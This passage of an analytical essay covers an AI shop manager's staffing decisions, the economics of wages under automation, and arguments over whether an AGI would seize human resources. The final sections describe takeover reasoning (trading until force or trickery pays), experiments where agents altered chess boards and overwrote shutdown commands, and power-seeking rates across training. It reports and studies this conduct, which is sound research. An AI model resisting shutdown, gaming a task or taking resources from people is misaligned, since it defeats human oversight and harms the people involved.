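If the staff member's second message supplied a fact Luna had overlooked, Luna was right to change its advice. According to LobsterBlog, however, the manager made it clear that dismissal was the desired outcome, in which case Luna may only have been agreeing with the manager. Either way, a person raised the question, corrected the first answer and approved the second. Andon Labs did much more than approve whatever the machine recommended, so this was not a decision handoff in Kokotajlo's sense. It was closer to what Fortune had described a year earlier, with a human manager asking a chatbot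 whether to dismiss someone.

Andon Labs also remained the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's pay. At the launch, it promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. He thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

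Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch. The Next Web names the same model for the dismissal, but TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. By December, a tablet in the shop identified it as Claude Fable 5.2, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows. Luna has therefore run on different models under the same name. An employee could find that a boss with the same name and records treated lateness quite differently on Friday than on Monday.

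### The same case with other models

To see how much the decision depended on the model, Andon Labs gave the case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. The more capable models did so more consistently, though GPT-5.6 Terra never did. When someone on X predicted that OpenAI's older GPT-4o wouldn't dismiss the employee either, Andon Labs tested it, and it did so in 20 per cent of runs.

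Three runs are too few to judge any one model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time would do so in all three runs one time in eight. The pattern across models is better evidence. It suggests that Luna was lenient in good part because it had no handbook, since most of the models could be strict once they had the rules and the record.

Critics had accused GPT-4o of telling users what they wanted to hear. If the replays hinted that the researchers wanted a dismissal, one might expect such a model to dismiss the employee more often than the others did, not less. But it may have been trying to please the employee instead, so the result doesn't settle whether the models were following the researchers' wishes. Dismissal was also easy to defend in this case, so the result can't show how often a model would dismiss someone who had done nothing wrong, which most employees would want to know.

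The models were less careful about hiring. Luna's preferred replacement had changed jobs often, and there were several other concerns about the application. The models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays, treating the many jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the previous employee's behaviour, they decided to check references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna then failed to reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring again. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference, and turned the applicant down when no referee could confirm the work history.

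The checks that Luna omitted are easy to automate. A few lines of ordinary code could count late arrivals and send a warning after the third, or block a job offer until someone had entered a reference. Such code would apply the handbook every time, but it couldn't distinguish a lazy employee from one whose child was ill. A company could combine the code with an AI agent, so that the code made the agent ask about repeated lateness and the agent considered the employee's explanation. Employees would then lose much of the leniency that Luna's staff received by accident.

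### The argument that automated firms will win

Petersson expects AI systems to run entire companies and employ people. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders say this will happen regardless. The main argument for this view is that competition will force owners to automate management.

Suppose two shops each sell $40,000 of goods a month and spend $34,000 on everything except management. One pays a human manager $6,000 and breaks even, while the other pays $1,000 for an AI agent and makes a profit of $5,000. The second shop can then cut its prices by up to 12.5 per cent. The first can't match this without making a loss, so its owner has to automate too or close.

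The advantage grows if the firm expands. A good human manager takes years to train and can be in only one shop at a time, but an owner can run copies of a good agent in a thousand shops and correct a mistake in all of them at once. The agent doesn't have to be excellent. In 2025 Billy Perrigo of TIME quoted the vending machine researchers, who wrote that AI "will just have to be competitive with human performance at a lower cost". Investors are already backing related products. Skan AI has raised $63 million to watch how office staff work and build agents that copy them, according to The Next Web.

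Andon Market's losses are weak evidence that its AI manager did a bad job, because a new shop has to buy stock and fittings, and many human owners lose money in their first months. Andon Labs also says it never expected a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. If that is right, sales are also a poor measure of the AI's management, because some customers came to see the AI. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day, that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease.

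Mistakes and supervision weaken the argument more. In the example, the agent's advantage disappears if its errors cost the shop $5,000 a month more than a human manager's would, through unwanted stock, lost sales and days closed. The owner must also pay someone to notice when the agent has forgotten a rule. If this takes 15 minutes a day for each shop, one supervisor on $6,000 a month can cover 32 shops for about $190 each, and the owner keeps most of the saving. But Andon Labs' staff let the lateness continue for months even though they were closely watching a single shop. A supervisor with 32 shops would probably have missed it for longer, and if all the agents were copies of one model, all 32 shops might have the same problem.

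The automated firm's real rivals will also use AI. A human manager who has an agent order the stock and draft the rota can look after several shops, which spreads the $6,000 salary across them and removes much of the automated firm's advantage. Removing the last person is worthwhile only if the agent makes the remaining decisions better, or so much more cheaply that the difference in quality doesn't matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to improve on an AI's results only at tasks they do better than the AI. People still seem to be better at managing staff in 2026, since people at Andon Labs had to correct Luna over both the dismissal and the hire. The improvement in the vending business suggests that this may not last.

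Firms compete for workers as well as customers. If many people find an AI boss nauseating, an automated firm may have to pay them more, as Luna already did. Others will like being left alone, but some of them may turn up late. Sam makes a broader objection in *The Bad Boss Theory of AI*. When many business leaders first thought about AI, they thought about how many employees it would let them dismiss. Sam argues that this view of people leads organisations to fail whether or not they adopt AI. This is a fair warning about bad managers, but it doesn't show that a well-run automated firm would fail.

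If the argument is right, competition would also affect how AI managers treat their staff. Andon Labs tested models on cases where an employee's interests conflicted with those of the business. According to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. An owner losing customers to a cheaper rival would have a reason to choose GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers would have a reason to make more models like it. Petersson told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

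## What human labour is worth when machines do most of the thinking

A person can be worse than a machine at every kind of work and still be worth hiring because of comparative advantage, an idea economists trace to David Ricardo. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one thing a worker gives up to produce another.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 designs or 10 deliveries, and a person can make 1 design or 5 deliveries. The machine is better at both. But in the time one delivery takes, the machine could make 10 designs, while the person could make only 0.2 of one. If the machine's owner needs 5 deliveries, the machine can make them in half an hour and spend the other half making 50 designs. If the person makes the deliveries, the machine can make 100 designs. The owner gains by giving her anything less than 50 designs for the work, and she gains from anything more than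 1, which is all she could have made in the same hour. If she gets 20, the owner keeps 80, and both are much better off.

### The wage ceiling

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from the trade, but the person may still earn too little to live on. Her hour is worth up to 50 designs only because the owner has one machine and would have to take it off other work to make the deliveries itself. If the owner can rent more machines for $2 an hour, each delivery will cost 20 cents, so nobody will pay her more than $1 for the five she makes in an hour. Deliveries still pay her better than designs, because machines make designs for 2 cents each. But to earn $15 in an hour, she would have to make 75 deliveries, or machines would have to rent for $30 an hour.

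The ceiling is much higher when machines are scarce. If no more were available and each earned $200 an hour from designs, using one for half an hour to make her deliveries would cost $100, so her deliveries could be worth almost that much. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that radiologists keep the tasks that need a lot of context because the computing power those tasks would use could read thousands of other scans instead. It also accepts that wages can fall if computing power becomes cheap enough.

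A dollar might buy a lot in such an economy, since it would pay for 50 designs or 5 deliveries. Food and housing would be harder to afford, because they need land and energy that machines can also use. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and points out that producing food takes a lot of energy.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, examines an economy in which AGI can replace a worker at any task, including physical ones. Running more AGI systems then has the same effect on wages as adding workers. In a standard model, output depends on labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*, for instance in proportion to *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1. If the number of workers alone rises tenfold, wages fall by 60 per cent. If buildings and equipment also increase tenfold, wages still fall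 by 21 per cent because the supply of land is fixed. Better technology could offset that loss by raising productivity 26 per cent.

Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years but must slow as technology approaches physical limits. In a poor farming society, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. Machines that cost less to run than a person needs to live on would remove that floor. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Even if wages fell that far, people might live comfortably on dividends or state support.

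### What happened to horses

Horses presumably had a comparative advantage over engines at something, but engines still replaced them. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that people are different in three ways. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. People can also use new technology to produce more, which horses could not do. Finally, the owners of engines spent their new wealth on things horses could not provide, while the owners of AI may spend theirs on things people provide, such as restaurant meals, healthcare and handmade goods.

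The first difference matters because many pessimistic models, including Barnett's, treat people and AI as perfect substitutes, meaning that one AI system replaces the same number of people in every job. *You are not a horse* contends that the pessimists' argument depends entirely on this assumption. But the wage ceiling holds without it. In the delivery example, the machine replaces 100 people at design and only two at delivery, and the person still earns at most $1 an hour. Tabarrok similarly concedes that the goods people make could become so abundant that their prices fall faster than human productivity rises.

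The other two differences are stronger. A driver whose new vehicle lets her make 50 deliveries an hour instead of 5 can earn ten times as much at the same price per delivery, provided the machine gains less from the vehicle than she does. Spending on human services also helps, but no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

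### Two models of full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of compute can reproduce any kind of human work, that the supply of compute grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

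A thousand people can make only 5,000 deliveries an hour, however many designs the machines produce. If deliveries are a bottleneck, owners will eventually use some machines for deliveries as well as designs. From then on, an hour of a person's time is worth the half-hour of machine time it saves. Supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the compute needed to replace it would cost, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

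Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers can perform about 10^21. At 10^17 for each of five billion workers, human labour would be equivalent to 5 × 10^26 operations a second. If computing capacity grew about 500,000-fold to match that, labour's share would be at most half. If it grew another hundredfold, labour's share would be about 1 per cent.

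Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because workers would have to outbid businesses using AGI to get them. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources, and adds that people own the land as well as their labour, though this would do little for people who own no land.

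*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which tasks differ in how much compute they require, and machines become able to do harder ones over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so wages depend on whether people are scarce relative to the work that only they can do. Suppose machines have four times the total working capacity of people. While machines can do less than 80 per cent of tasks, people are scarce in the remaining tasks and earn high wages. Beyond 80 per cent, there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and this competition brings all wages down to what a machine earns for the same work. If investment raises the machines' capacity to nine times that of people, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

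Wages thus depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases, output grows much faster than it does now, but wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. In another scenario, a burst of automation still leaves many difficult tasks to people, and wages crash but recover once investment catches up. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising indefinitely.

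Total wages hold up in Restrepo's model and collapse in Korinek and Suh's because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy where machines can do none of the work, while Korinek and Suh describe a fall from the peak that workers reach when machines do most of it. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would have been with no automation, if technology is otherwise unchanged. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so Restrepo's guarantee would still allow a large pay cut.

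How workers fare during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily and workers move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is finding the right algorithm, people can lose their livelihoods suddenly, while the remaining workers earn a large premium until someone learns to automate their tasks too.

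### What could keep human work valuable

Some physical tasks may stay too expensive to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that arithmetic is easy for computers and walking across a room is hard, roughly the reverse of what is true for people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model. If automating essential physical work takes enough compute, people keep doing that work for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. They do it indefinitely only if compute stops growing or no amount of compute could automate the work. Korinek estimates that just 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive. That protects most workers for now, but it also means anyone who automates physical work stands to make a lot of money.

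Checking machines' work could be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that wages may rise for people who can verify what machines produce, as such people become scarce. But verifiers would earn a premium for accuracy only if they caught enough errors, and the medical studies described earlier suggest this is difficult when the machine is better than they are. If they caught too few, employers would be paying them mainly to accept liability.

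Customers may also want a person for her own sake, as they do at a concert. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind can have a large effect on spending. In its example, a consumer's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. With one unit of each, people spend 9 per cent of their income on human services. If machine-made goods increase to five units while human services stay at one, the share rises to 52 per cent. At ten units it reaches 99 per cent, because machine-made goods are then so plentiful that another one adds almost no satisfaction.

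Forethought doubts this will happen. Other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and governments may never feel they have enough weapons while their rivals are buying more. Human services also take up customers' time. Someone might skip even a free live show if machines offer a much better way to spend the evening. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1 per cent of US output, and its wages make up less than 0.6 per cent. Even if spending on live performance soared, a few stars might take most of the money.

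Legal requirements can protect wages more directly, because a cheap machine can't replace a person where the law requires one. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. But a rule that a person must sign a document creates well-paid work only if few people qualify to sign. If any adult qualifies, applicants will bid the fee down, and one of them may be able to sign thousands of documents a day. Lawmakers would also face pressure to repeal such rules if the rules made services expensive.

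The need for customers gives no single firm a reason to keep its staff, since they buy only a small share of what it sells. Daniel Miessler, a security specialist, claims that a company's ideal number of human employees is zero. The economist Alex Imas replies with a popular argument, that if nobody works, nobody can buy the products (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*). This is a good reason for governments to worry about incomes. Korinek also denies that the economy as a whole needs human demand. Owners could spend the income, or machines could produce goods for other machines.

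### Workers directed by AI

AI may be able to plan physical work well before there are enough robots to carry it out. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) therefore propose in *The Industrial Explosion* that advanced AI would first change industry by directing human workers. Fully automated robot factories would come next, followed eventually by machines that build things on a very small scale.

In the first stage, workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow what they do. The system could tell a fitter which bolt to tighten next, rearrange a factory so that parts arrive when needed, or revise the plan for a building site when a delivery is late. Many of these workers would have lost office jobs.

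| Source of the increase | Estimated effect on physical output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People move from cognitive to manual work |

Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold increase, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. They call their work a rough research note and say the gain would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. They also warn that higher productivity might come with less freedom for workers.

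Ten times looks high, even as a rough estimate. Some top firms are productive because they already have the best workers, so multiplying the first two figures partly counts the same advantage twice. A fast worker may also owe her speed to strength or long practice, which an earpiece can't supply. A bricklayer who works twice as fast also needs twice as many bricks. Current AI managers are far from this standard. The café staff, for example, had to explain to theirs what an oven does to eggs.

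The third figure is also hard to reach. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.4 per cent of US workers are in cognitive occupations, defined as management, professional, sales and office work. Doubling the number of workers in all other occupations would require about 60 per cent of cognitive workers to switch. In the 2010s, only 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside the cognitive group.

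It is also unclear how long this stage would last. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the machinery AI needs for physical work is fairly easy to build, and that physical output would double roughly every year. At that rate a million robots would become a billion in ten years, so people might have a decade or less of directed work.

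Manual wages could be high while robots are scarce, because AI can't do physical work without them. But workers may become more interchangeable when they follow an AI's instructions, which Davidson and Hadshar suggest could make pay more equal. Korinek and colleagues cite earlier work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating the routine parts of a job raises the pay for what remains, while automating the expert parts lowers it. A driver who once earned more for knowing every street loses that advantage when anyone can follow a satnav. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers one future in which AI changes which expertise people need and another in which human expertise loses its economic value.

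### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid work AI can do. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

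An AI agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still take work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges $300 for a project, an AI attempt costs $10, and checking the result costs $20. A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails saves money once the AI succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, trying the AI first would have raised the average cost to about $323. At 41.3 per cent, the average cost is about $206, and the freelancer loses about two projects in five. Lower costs might lead clients to order more projects, which would restore some of that work. The calculation assumes that the client can tell a good result from a bad one. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it provides no evidence about deliveries.

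Figures for the whole economy are harder to interpret. US employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. This doesn't show that AI is responsible, because labour's share had been falling for decades before people used chatbots at work. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, which they think could mean that the effects will stay small or that they have only just begun.

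In a study published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues modelled three scenarios for 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. Their model starts with a labour share of 60 per cent. This is not comparable with the 49.6 per cent above, because broader measures usually also count part of what self-employed people earn.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
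|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Workers' total income need not fall when labour's share of the economy does. In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI and labour's share is about a quarter smaller, so workers' combined income is almost the same. Office workers lose roughly what other workers gain, and owners of capital receive nearly all the growth.

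Workers do worse if investment responds slowly. When Korinek and colleagues made capital harder to expand, the average wage in the extreme scenario fell from 9.7 per cent above its level without AI to 9.2 per cent below it. The outcome again depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation, but over a few years instead of decades. The model excludes rapid advances in robotics, so the 34 per cent gain for builders, carers and drivers might last only until robots are cheap enough to compete with them.

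## Whether an artificial general intelligence would treat people as a resource

The models in the previous section assume that whoever runs the machines will buy what they want from people rather than take it. Companies mostly have to buy it, because courts and police would stop them from taking it. An AGI that pursued its own goals might not face the same limits. If it didn't, how it treated people would depend on what it was trying to achieve and what people could do to resist it.

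### The argument from resources

The best-known argument on this question holds that a powerful AI system could be dangerous even if its goal were harmless. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it more general, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gave it its most quoted form. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

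1. An AGI could have almost any goal, because intelligence does not by itself bring concern for people.
2. More resources, such as energy, land and computing power, help with almost any goal.
3. A capable system will therefore tend to acquire resources, whatever its goal is.
4. People are physical resources themselves, and they control many others.
5. A system that places no value on people has no reason to spare them, except where sparing them serves its goal.
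6. Such a system will therefore take what people have once it can do so at an acceptable cost.

Here, a system has a goal only in the sense that it reliably chooses actions that bring about some result. Bostrom (2012) defends the first premise in *The Superintelligent Will* by pointing out that skill at planning can serve any purpose. An extremely intelligent system could use its intelligence only to calculate the digits of pi.

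Acquiring resources is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to achieve another goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot built only to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess while switched off, and it would break into other computers to copy itself. Even a modest goal may not limit what a system acquires. Bostrom considers a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the system would have no reason to stop unless checking had some drawback for it.

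Bostrom says in a footnote that people might be threats to such a system, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". The land and energy people use are worth far more than their bodies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the sunlight falling on a square metre of land at roughly 10 million joules a day. A hectare of cropland feeds about five people at the world average. Solar panels covering that hectare and turning a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 230 kilowatts, enough to run some 200 of the chips in AI data centres.

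The fifth premise makes the conclusion conditional. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the argument doesn't apply to a system that developers have successfully trained to care about people.

### Useful, in the way, or using too much

People could matter to an artificial general intelligence in three ways. They may be useful to it, for their labour or because it needs somebody to sign a lease. They may be in its way, because they could switch it off or because their houses stand where it would build. Or they may only consume resources that it could use for something else.

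As robots improve, people who were useful to an AGI can become obstacles to it, and then mere consumers. Suppose an AGI runs a data centre outside a small town. At first its robots can't replace a failed pump, so it needs 500 technicians. The technicians need homes, shops and a hospital, so the AGI has a reason to keep the whole town running.

Later the robots can do nine-tenths of the repairs, and 50 technicians are enough. Most of the residents are now of no use to the system, but they can still cut its power line or vote against its plans to expand. They have become an obstacle, so the system may benefit from keeping them happy.

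Finally, the robots do all the repairs and guard the power line. The residents can no longer help or hinder the system, but they still use electricity, water and land. The system's goal has not changed, and none of this requires it to be hostile to them.

Legal standing might protect a few people for longer than their labour does, but a system powerful enough to ignore the courts would not need anyone to sign legal documents for it.

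### When trade beats taking

People who are useful to the system are safe only if it gains more by dealing with them than by taking what they have. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not whether one side could gain more by theft. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this question in response to writers who expected intelligent machines to become ethical because cooperation benefits them. In their model, a system trades with people only while it gains more from trade than from force or other means. They think this incentive to trade would protect people from a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

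Let *T* be what the system gains from trade and *R* what it would gain by taking everything. Let *C* be the cost of the conflict, *q* the chance that the system loses it, and *L* what losing would cost. A system that cares only about its expected gain will trade if

*T* > (1 − *q*)*R* − *qL* − *C*

Suppose everything people control is worth 100 units to the system. A conflict would use up 20 units, and if the system lost, it would lose another 100 because people would shut it down. Trade is worth 50 units, of which 30 come from the resources people are willing to sell and 20 from the repairs they do. If the system has a 30 per cent chance of losing, taking everything by force has an expected value of 70 − 30 − 20, or 20 units, so it does better to trade.

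| Situation | Gain from trade | Expected gain from taking |
|---|---|---|
| People do repairs, 30% chance of losing | 50 | 20 |
| Robots do repairs, 30% chance of losing | 30 | 20 |
| Robots do repairs, 10% chance of losing | 30 | 60 |
| As in the row above, but losing costs 500 | 30 | 20 |
| As in the third row, but the system counts harm to people as a cost of 40 | 30 | 20 |

Robots that do the repairs make trade less valuable to the system, for the same reason that they put a ceiling on wages. While people do the repairs, trade is better than fighting as long as the system's chance of losing is above 15 per cent. Once robots do them, that chance has to be above 25 per cent. In this example, the robots alone don't make fighting the better choice, and the system must also become more likely to win. Both changes may well happen together, since robots that can maintain a power station can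 probably defend one too.

A system could take things from people without violence. If it could trick them into signing over their land, it would lose much less than it would by fighting for the land, and it might face almost no risk.

A system that expected to have a better chance of seizing people's resources later would also have a reason to trade peacefully until then. Years of fair dealing would therefore be weak evidence that the fair dealing would continue. Bostrom warns that a system that cooperated only because it benefited would turn on people as soon as it expected to achieve more by destroying them.

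### What the formal results assume

Several researchers have tried to prove parts of the argument mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, where the system scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. If the system can get more resources out of a region than it puts in, and those resources would raise its score elsewhere, every best plan includes taking them. This holds even if the system is indifferent to what happens in that region. If it does value the region, it will still take the resources unless that would lose at least as much value there as it gains elsewhere.

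This result implies that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. The far greater supply of energy in space wouldn't make the Earth's energy worthless, so it isn't a reason to hope that such an AI would leave the Earth alone.

The model assumes a system that finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. It also treats the system as separate from the world it acts on and represents other powerful agents only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits and say their model does not show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous.

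*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and shows that keeping options open is the best choice for most goals a system might have. In a simple example, a system can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves the system's goal, three-quarters of such systems would avoid switching off.

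Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies by adding a place he calls Dreamland, which the system can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, the same reasoning implies that 96 systems in 100 will go there. By that logic, people could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland. One can object that any sensible system would see the 96 states as nearly the same. Thorstad sympathises with this objection but points out that it also undermines the original result, which came from counting states rather than asking what the system valued.

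The reply is a convincing argument against using the theorem to estimate probabilities for real systems, because developers do not choose a system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues themselves describe their theorem as a result about optimal behaviour that later work would have to extend to trained systems.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. A system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by stopping to hoard resources. Gallow assumes that a system's goals are random and asks which choices they would favour. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to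 keep the same goals and to prefer choices that leave more options later, but no general tendency to acquire resources or try to survive.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He assumes only that a system chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best, whatever those goals are, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that such systems tend to seek power. But the claim often doesn't predict what a system will do. If one option brings more land and another more computing power, nobody can say which brings more power without knowing the system's goals. The claim is more useful for prediction when a system has a good chance of near-total control, since that would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives. This fits the trade-or-take example, in which the system turned on people only when it became likely to win.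 Experience with weaker systems may therefore be a poor guide to how a much stronger one would behave.

### Whether training would make people matter

Developers do not have to build a system that is indifferent to people. Thorstad thinks the argument underestimates how well modern training conveys human values. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives.

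Russell's example is most plausible for a system whose single goal is written as a formula. Language models, by contrast, have learned from human writing what people mean by their requests. But a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may not act on it when it has real power. The argument's first premise allows for a system that understands morality perfectly but is not motivated by it.

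Training can also instil a goal that resembles the intended one but leads to different behaviour in new situations. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this agent was primitive, and that such errors become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also argues that the case for catastrophe needs errors far larger than anyone has demonstrated. A system that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous.

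This is a strong objection to the claim that disaster is likely. It is a weaker reason to give a particular system great power, because the betrayal test described earlier may require a failure rate far lower than developers can measure.

Exactly what the system values also matters. In the last row of the table, concern for people worth 40 units was enough to keep the peace, but a system that cared only about how long people lived might keep them all indoors under guard. Luna, the AI shop manager, was lenient, but that was not the same as caring about the staff as a whole. In a toy example by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the system does value the region where people live, but it rearranges that region to suit its own values, and whatever the residents wanted is lost unless the system happens to want the same thing.

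### Law and rival systems

Many people expect the law to restrain AI systems as it restrains companies. In the condition for trade, the law raises both a system's chance of losing and how much it would lose. The law deters a system as long as the police, the courts and any machines they use would act against it for breaking the law. If copies of that system were running the police computers, the deterrent would be much weaker.

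Rival AI systems could help in the same way. Bostrom accepts that competition complicates his argument in ways that nobody fully understands. In the example, trade would become the better choice again if a coalition of rivals raised the penalty for losing from 100 to 500 units. Systems that make agreements with one another also have a reason to keep their word, and a system that robbed people would show its rivals that it could not be relied on. Bostrom mentions that a system might even adopt keeping promises as a goal, if others could verify this and would then be willing to deal with it.

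But rival AI systems protect people only if they have a reason to object when people lose out. Two logging companies that compete for a forest do not protect the birds in it. AI systems might agree to divide people's property among themselves and then respect each other's shares. People would be safer if at least some of the systems valued human welfare, or if the same rules protected human and AI property and were hard to change for one group alone.

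### Evidence from recent models

No existing model has been in a position to take control from people, so experiments can test only parts of the argument. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two experiments. In one, AI agents playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially when told they could not win by normal play. In the other, models instructed to shut down partway through a series of maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when researchers had explicitly told them not to.

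Both results fit the idea that a system will remove obstacles to its goal. But the models were trying to finish the task in front of them and gained no lasting power. Telling a model that it can't win normally may also suggest that the experimenter wants it to try something else.

If the argument is right, reinforcement learning might make models seek power more, because it rewards them directly for achieving results. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers had released versions from many stages of its training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model then judged whether each answer expressed power-seeking reasoning.

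| Stage of training | Answers with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| Late in reinforcement learning (step 1,375) | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

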